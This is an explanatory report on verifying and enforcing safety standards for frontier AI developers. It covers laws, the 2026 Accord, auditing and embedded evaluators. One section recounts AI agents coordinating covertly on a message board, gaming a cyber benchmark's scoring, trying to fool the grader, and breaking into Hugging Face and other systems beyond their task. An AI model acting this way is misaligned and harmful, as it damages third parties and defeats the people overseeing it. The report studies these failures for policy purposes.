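# Verifying and sustaining industry safety standards for frontier AI developers

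## Why competing AI developers might need a common standard

An industry safety standard for frontier AI is a set of minimum requirements that would apply to every company building the most capable AI models. The companies could agree on one among themselves, or a government could impose one. Interest grew quickly in 2026, when leaders of several such companies began to say that no company could safely slow down alone.

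Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They compete for customers and investors, and a lead in capability helps them win both. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Governments compete as well. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

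Discussion centres on three possible harms. The first is cyberattack. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The second is help with weapons. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, including help in building biological and chemical weapons. The third is loss of control, in which one or many copies of a model pursue goals that nobody gave them and people cannot easily stop them. Estimates of that risk are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

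### The race problem

Safety work costs time. A developer that tests a model for two more months, or holds back a training run until it understands a fault, releases later than it could have. A rival that skips the work can release first and take the customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the cost in a post that Huamani and Chan (2026) quote in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs." (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

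Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend those two months. If both do, neither loses ground and both models are safer. If only one does, it falls behind, and the careless developer releases its model anyway. Hurrying therefore looks better to each developer whatever it expects the other to do, so both hurry, even though both would have preferred that both wait. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

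Even without rivals, a developer would have reason to spend less on safety than the public would want, because it collects the revenue from an early release but pays for only part of the damage if something goes wrong. The people whose systems fail or whose data leaks bear the rest, a cost that economists call an externality.

There are reasons to doubt how much the dilemma constrains developers. An accident hurts the developer too, and some precautions impose so little burden that a developer can take them whatever its rivals do. Altman himself said OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and to a long history of technology companies saying one thing while their lobbyists do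 the opposite. A company that says it cannot slow down alone may be describing its incentives accurately and still be making an excuse. The argument for acting jointly is strongest for the most burdensome precautions, above all long delays, and weak for those that impose little burden.

### Standards and cartels

A baseline standard sets the minimum safety requirements that every covered developer must meet, such as running certain tests before a model goes into use. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a claim about its models or conduct is true. Enforcement makes breaking the standard worse for a developer than keeping it, for example through a fine or a lost contract. A written standard does little without verification and enforcement because, in the dilemma, a developer that has promised to wait still gains by not waiting if nobody can tell or nobody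 responds.

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output, prices or other competition between them. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts such agreements because they usually come at customers' expense. A safety agreement can also limit competition. For example, the three coach companies serving a town might agree that no driver will spend more than eight hours a day at the wheel. This makes passengers and other road users safer, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. But the companies can now run fewer late coaches without worrying that a rival will fill the gap, and all three can charge more for the remaining seats. If they also persuade the bus station to turn away any newcomer that hasn't passed their own inspection, the arrangement protects their profits as well as the public. Nobody can tell which purpose came first from the text alone,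 without evidence about whether eight hours is the right limit and who set it.

An agreement among AI developers to hold back models until they pass certain tests would raise the question of who should set the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September 2026 that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, which gives Gomez an interest in the matter but does not make his objection wrong.

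### From voluntary commitments to 2026

The developers' first joint promises were voluntary. In July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the text of the commitments, is based on the principles of safety, security and trust, and gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public.

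The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported sixteen signatories, and the UK government's page for the commitments (2024) shows that others joined later. The commitments went further than the 2023 promises. Signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by early 2025, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In a safety framework, a developer states its own risk thresholds and the safeguards it will apply at each.

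That last step made the promises more concrete, but each developer still wrote its own rules. Two companies could both honour the Seoul commitments while accepting quite different levels of risk, and the stricter one would bear the extra cost. Solving the race problem requires giving each developer assurance about its rivals, which the commitments did not do.

By spring 2026 the US government had taken a larger role in testing AI models. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It also announced renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The developers still disagreed about who should decide the pace of AI development. In June Anthropic wrote that the world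 should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" it, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The developers were closer to agreement on outside testing. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI had not yet disclosed what its agents had been doing that month.

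### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The main sources are OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026); a longer technical report that accompanies it; and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research.

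OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, without safeguards that its public products have, so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up.

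The first signs had come two months earlier, in May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a software store that many of the isolated computers shared. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' activity knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI repaired and later rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage had not realized that the agents were communicating.

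A day later the agents had a new message board. By 13 July roughly 1,200 of them had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some thought that other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online and shared them with the others. By the next afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. A few refused, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined quickly, even though their written reasoning showed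 that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

The effort did not even help the agents, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check they were guarding against.

The agents did real but limited damage. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It did not know who was responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after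 the agents had returned to its network and were gaining administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two intrusions the next day and announced the link on 21 July. The incident imposed an externality, because an outside company found the intrusion first and paid for the clean-up.

Two details matter for what a standard would have to cover. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it.

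The outside investigators disclosed several limits on their work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the investigators made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that companies might be deterred from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, but their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of what the agents did during the incident therefore has independent support, but the account of why OpenAI missed the warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

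### Why executives moved towards joint action

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A week after the disclosure, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

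Carelessness at one company soon became a less plausible explanation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then, METR had documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

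Amodei drew the most explicit conclusion in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes pacing, meaning slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Amodei gives two reasons for a change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. Amodei grants that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but fears that stronger models behaving the same way could, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the incident itself does not establish the date. Amodei asked every frontier developer to act as though the incident had been its own.

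The incident supports some kinds of joint action better than others. OpenAI could have prevented much of it alone by running monitors it already had and acting on the June alarm, and it began its repairs without waiting for anyone. In its published explanation, OpenAI discussed training, monitoring and escalation, and did not attribute the lapses to competitive pressure. The aftermath does show what a developer can lose by being cautious. OpenAI reported that the pause caused significant cost and delays to its research, and no rival was obliged to share them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei said at the time that how to address the risks was "still under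 discussion".

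## Writing the baseline standard

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, formally named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They therefore still have most of the drafting to do.

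The standard's writers can borrow from three longer texts. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet those duties, and independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that decline, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act.

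California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the changes replaced much of the Act with language similar to California's. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

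### Who is covered

All three laws set their first threshold by training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that amount, which gives its provider extra safety duties. Despite this lower threshold, the European Commission expects the safety chapter of the Code to be relevant to only a small number of providers.

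Compute has a practical advantage over capability as a test of who is covered, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts but learns what the model can do only afterwards. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Better training methods produce the same capability with less training compute, and a model can perform better on hard tasks by running for longer. The AI Act makes some allowance for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it, and by letting a provider above the threshold argue that its model poses no such risk.

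The two American states add a revenue test. A developer whose training run crosses the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. Instead of revenue, New York's legislators originally used a test of whether the compute for a model cost more than $100 million. Compute cost tracks the scale of training more closely than revenue does, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

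California has at least planned for its definitions to become outdated. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but neither Mascellino nor Duball reports a definition of such a model. A missing definition does little harm while the only parties are six companies that chose to sign, but it would matter as soon as somebody wanted to hold another company to the same terms. A baseline standard could sensibly use compute to decide which developers have to test their models, and then use the test results to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

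### Which risks count

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
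- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that was already public in similar form doesn't count. Neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

These thresholds keep the laws from applying to everyday complaints about chatbots, but they also exclude much that a safety standard might usefully cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Because the definition covers foreseeable harm, a regulator could treat a small break-in as evidence of a much larger risk, but a developer could plausibly argue that it isn't.

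The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case. Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control resemble the risks on the American list. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, or of people who make important decisions. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's list is more complete than the American one but harder to enforce, because experts have better tests for whether a model can exploit a software flaw than for whether it can mislead an electorate.

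The Accord goes further than the longer texts in one respect, because it appears to cover intrusions however little damage they cause. According to Mascellino, it says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino mentions no minimum amount of damage. That wording covers the July break-in. A common standard should also set no minimum, since a small unauthorised intrusion is the kind of early warning that a threshold of 50 casualties would miss.

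### Triggers and safeguards

A duty needs an event that triggers it. Under SB 53, the main trigger is deployment, which means making a model available to an outside party for use. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part, before "or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The words "or concurrently with" allow a developer to publish its findings at the same time as it opens the model to customers, which leaves outsiders no time to question them before release.

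The EU process starts earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Under the Code, signatories run lighter checks at points in development that they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, and complete a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. They must normally also use independent external evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

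The requirements for responding to a bad result are much less definite. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations", but lets it choose which ones to apply. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the requirement almost word for word, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter. The Code lists examples of suitable measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. Signatories choose among them according to the risk.

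These approaches differ most clearly on security against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their practices for securing unreleased weights. The Code requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and criminals without government backing. It also lists specific measures, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them, and an inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the register exists.

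The Accord concentrates on who watches whom. Mascellino describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals people intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
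4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management similarly. The second layer might have helped in July, since a competent internal team should have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the tests. But a company could satisfy all four layers with weak controls in the first, as long as those controls work as intended.

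### Models inside the company

An unreleased prototype caused most of the damage in July, so one of the more consequential choices in writing a standard is whether it covers unreleased models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly cover models used internally. Both define a frontier model by its training, so an unreleased model can qualify, and both require a framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office of Emergency Services. New York requires the regulator to agree to a different schedule, which is the better rule. Both states keep the summaries confidential, so developers will not learn from them whether their competitors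 are being careful.

Under these provisions, a framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A few researchers running a prototype might not count, nor might a test like the one in July, however many agents took part.

The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Code, including its security measures, also covers models being developed for release, but it largely excludes prototypes that a company keeps internal permanently. The Accord covers both training and deployment. Its wording is the simplest and broadest of the four, and a common standard could adopt it with little rewriting.

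### Reporting and penalties

Deadlines are where the texts differ most, and also where an outsider can compare them most easily.

| Text | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
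| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | None reported | None |

The New York penalties come from BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation instead. The EU fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the Code carries no penalty. The Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

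What triggers the reporting deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief test makes it riskier for a company to leave an alarm uninvestigated. After the June alarm at OpenAI, for example, a regulator could at least have asked whether the facts already known were enough to support that belief.

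But it is doubtful that either state's law would have required a report. The theft of weights and the loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk has to meet the high threshold described above. The remaining category has no minimum level of harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to fool a scoring program, but whether a scoring program counts as monitoring is open to dispute. The two states have set short deadlines for a narrow class of events, so a baseline standard would gain more from also requiring reports of unauthorised access to outside systems than from cutting another day off the deadline.

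The American penalties are small for companies of this size. One violation of SB 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services receives broad powers to write and enforce rules. Duball found that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism for the Accord.

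### Self-written or common rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A large frontier developer in California that violates its framework risks a fine, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 carried no legal penalty.

There are good reasons to let developers write their own rules. They know their models better than any regulator. Testing methods change quickly, and a common rule that required the wrong test would spread the mistake to the whole industry. Everyone can also learn from how different frameworks perform. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the Accord's path towards self-regulation as a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions open.

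But making a developer's self-written rules enforceable also gives it a reason to keep them vague. Suppose one developer promises to run 40 named tests on every new model and to delay release if any score passes a stated limit, while another promises to evaluate severe risks "using appropriate methods". If both skip half of their usual tests, the first has broken the law, but the second probably has not. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" may help, depending on how much detail the regulator insists on.

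Rules that companies write for themselves also don't solve the race problem, because a rival can choose weaker ones. A common minimum applies to every company, and outsiders need to learn only one set of rules to judge them all. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should build on emerging industry practices to set safety and robustness standards and test the most advanced models before release, while keeping authority over the requirements. Microsoft has a stake in this proposal because it can afford to comply more easily than most companies.

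A common minimum also has risks. Companies may treat it as all that anyone can expect of them and drop precautions that went beyond it. The standard may also favor the companies that helped write it and burden smaller ones.

The Code sits between these positions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations worldwide. The steps are the same for all signatories: identify the risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable, and write down the reasons. But each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave that decision to the developer, and the Accord's signatories have announced no shared limit.

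SB 53 offers a way to combine the two kinds of rule, because every framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Accord's signatories agreed on a common minimum, California's law would already require each large frontier developer to explain publicly how it uses that minimum. The minimum could begin with duties that depend little on a model's design, such as keeping monitors switched on, securing weights and reporting intrusions. Developers could keep writing their own rules where scientific evidence is limited. But the signatories would eventually also have to agree on some limits on dangerous capabilities, because those limits can lead to long delays that no developer wants to bear alone.

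### Turning a promise into a clause

An outsider could almost never show that a developer had broken the commitment "We test for dangerous capabilities before release." A developer could meet it by asking a model three questions about explosives just before launch. The commitment does not specify the capabilities, the tests or the version of the model, and it does not require any action after a bad result.

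An outsider could check a clause like the following. The numbers are illustrative, and a real standard would need evidence for each.

> 1. The developer will use the standards body's current test set to test every model it trains with more than 10^26 operations for the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks and to evade human control.
> 2. It will complete the tests at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use the model, and before anyone inside uses it for work other than testing.
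> 3. It will test the version it intends to use or release, with refusal safeguards off and with at least the tools and running time the test set specifies. If it trains the model further, it will repeat the tests.
> 4. During the tests it will keep the model off the internet and run a monitor that can stop it.
> 5. If any score exceeds the limit in the test set, the developer will not use or release the model until an independent auditor confirms in writing that the required safeguards work.
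> 6. Within five working days of the last test, it will publish the test dates and scores and send the full logs to the standards body.

Suppose a developer finishes testing on 3 March and opens the model to customers on 20 March. Anyone who knows those dates can see that it waited 17 days instead of the required 30. If the published cyberattack score is 62 against a limit of 50, an outsider can ask for the auditor's letter. But if the developer cut the running time to a tenth of the required amount, only someone who had read the logs would find out, so that clause depends on an auditor with enough access.

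Paragraph 4 requires containment because the July incident began during this kind of test. A rule that required more testing but not containment could have made such an accident more likely. Paragraph 4 would still not cover the agents' earlier note-sharing during training, so the rules for training runs would need a similar clause.

Even with a clause this precise, a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model, because the model might perform worse in the test than in use, or the limit of 50 might be wrong. The standards body would have to revise the test set often and keep the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score well.

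The limits should be public. In August 2026 the leading developers agreed with the US government on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Advocacy groups called for its release in a September letter to President Trump, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If a framework is unpublished, a developer's customers cannot tell whether the developer is following it, and neither can competitors outside the arrangement.

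## Checking compliance with auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor is an outside organisation that examines a developer against a standard and reports its findings. The sample clause above needs an auditor because nobody can spot a shortened test without reading the logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains more rigorously than they check AI. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to information that developers do not publish. Some of these researchers work for METR or Apollo Research, and both organisations would probably receive some of the auditing work this proposal would create.

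### An audit from start to finish

The developer and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which claims the auditor will check, for which models and over what period. For the sample clause, the claim might be that the developer tested every model above the compute threshold as required between January and June. The easiest way to get a clean report is to keep the scope narrow. An auditor that agrees to look only at released models will miss problems with an internal prototype like the one that did most of the damage in July. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and auditors to be free to widen the scope when problems emerge.

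The two sides then agree on what the auditor can access. To check the clause, the auditor needs the test logs and something to compare them with, such as a list of training runs, since a developer could leave an embarrassing model out of the logs. Records of computing power can also help, and can be verified by separate methods. Access also puts the developer's secrets at risk, because a thief could steal them from the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. One remedy is for the developer to show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises.

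An auditor should gather several kinds of evidence, because any one of them can mislead. A log might show that a test ran for 20 hours but not that somebody had disabled half of the model's tools. An engineer might mention this in an interview, and repeating the test with all the tools enabled would show what difference that made.

A review that METR published in May shows how the remaining steps can go, although it covered only one section of one document and was much smaller than a full audit. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) read the argument along with unpublished material. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal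 much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research and development. A reviewer can therefore find a developer's evidence inadequate without finding its model dangerous, and a standard should have a way to respond to each problem.

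Before publishing a review, an auditor should let the developer correct factual errors but not negotiate the verdict. METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR promised a third version if anything in the revised report altered its opinion.

Anthropic had no obligation to change anything. A binding regime would set a deadline for the follow-up, such as 30 days for the developer to repeat its shortened tests. The auditor would then check the new logs and report any remaining problem to the standards body. Even a favorable finding goes out of date, in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

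### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same verdict on very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to let readers tell such audits apart.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the verdict supports | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies about a particular system | Claims about that system, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
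| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and the company's practices as a whole | Claims about risk across the company, with less reliance on its word | The near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few things taken on trust | Greater confidence than AAL-2, without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
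| AAL-4 | The same range, with the strongest checks on what the company supplies | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example tests five models properly and hides a sixth. An AAL-1 auditor would receive logs for the five and could correctly report that those tests met the clause. An AAL-2 auditor, who can also interview staff and see how the company allocated its computing power, would have a fair chance of noticing the sixth. If the developer had also forged the allocation records and told staff what to say, only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident of finding out.

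The levels describe the evidence behind a verdict, not whether it favors the developer, so a developer can fail an AAL-2 audit and still deserve credit for allowing one. Rivals who fear a secret project want the assurance of AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. Early agreements should therefore focus on duties that an AAL-2 auditor can check.

A more basic doubt is whether auditors have anything definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the outside investigators of the July incident, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra argues that developers rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about loss of control, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A developer may also have unintentionally trained its model to do well on the published tests.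 These are strong objections to certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker objections to checking that a monitor was running on a given date, which is the kind of duty that would have mattered most in July.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An audit usually reviews a period that has ended. In July, OpenAI's repairs happened to erase the agents' early notes to one another, so an auditor arriving in the autumn might have found no trace of them in the store where they first appeared. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer, could have seen such notes while they still existed.

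In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators, as the first step in a plan for slowing AI development. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

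Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to the people making those decisions, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model, which cannot be determined by testing the model alone.

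An embedded evaluator might still have missed the July attack. OpenAI's staff had full access, received an alarm in June and let the run continue. But an evaluator with no stake in the deadline might have asked why the monitoring system was off, and one with a duty to report incidents would have had to decide in writing whether the alarm counted as an incident.

### Who has been let in

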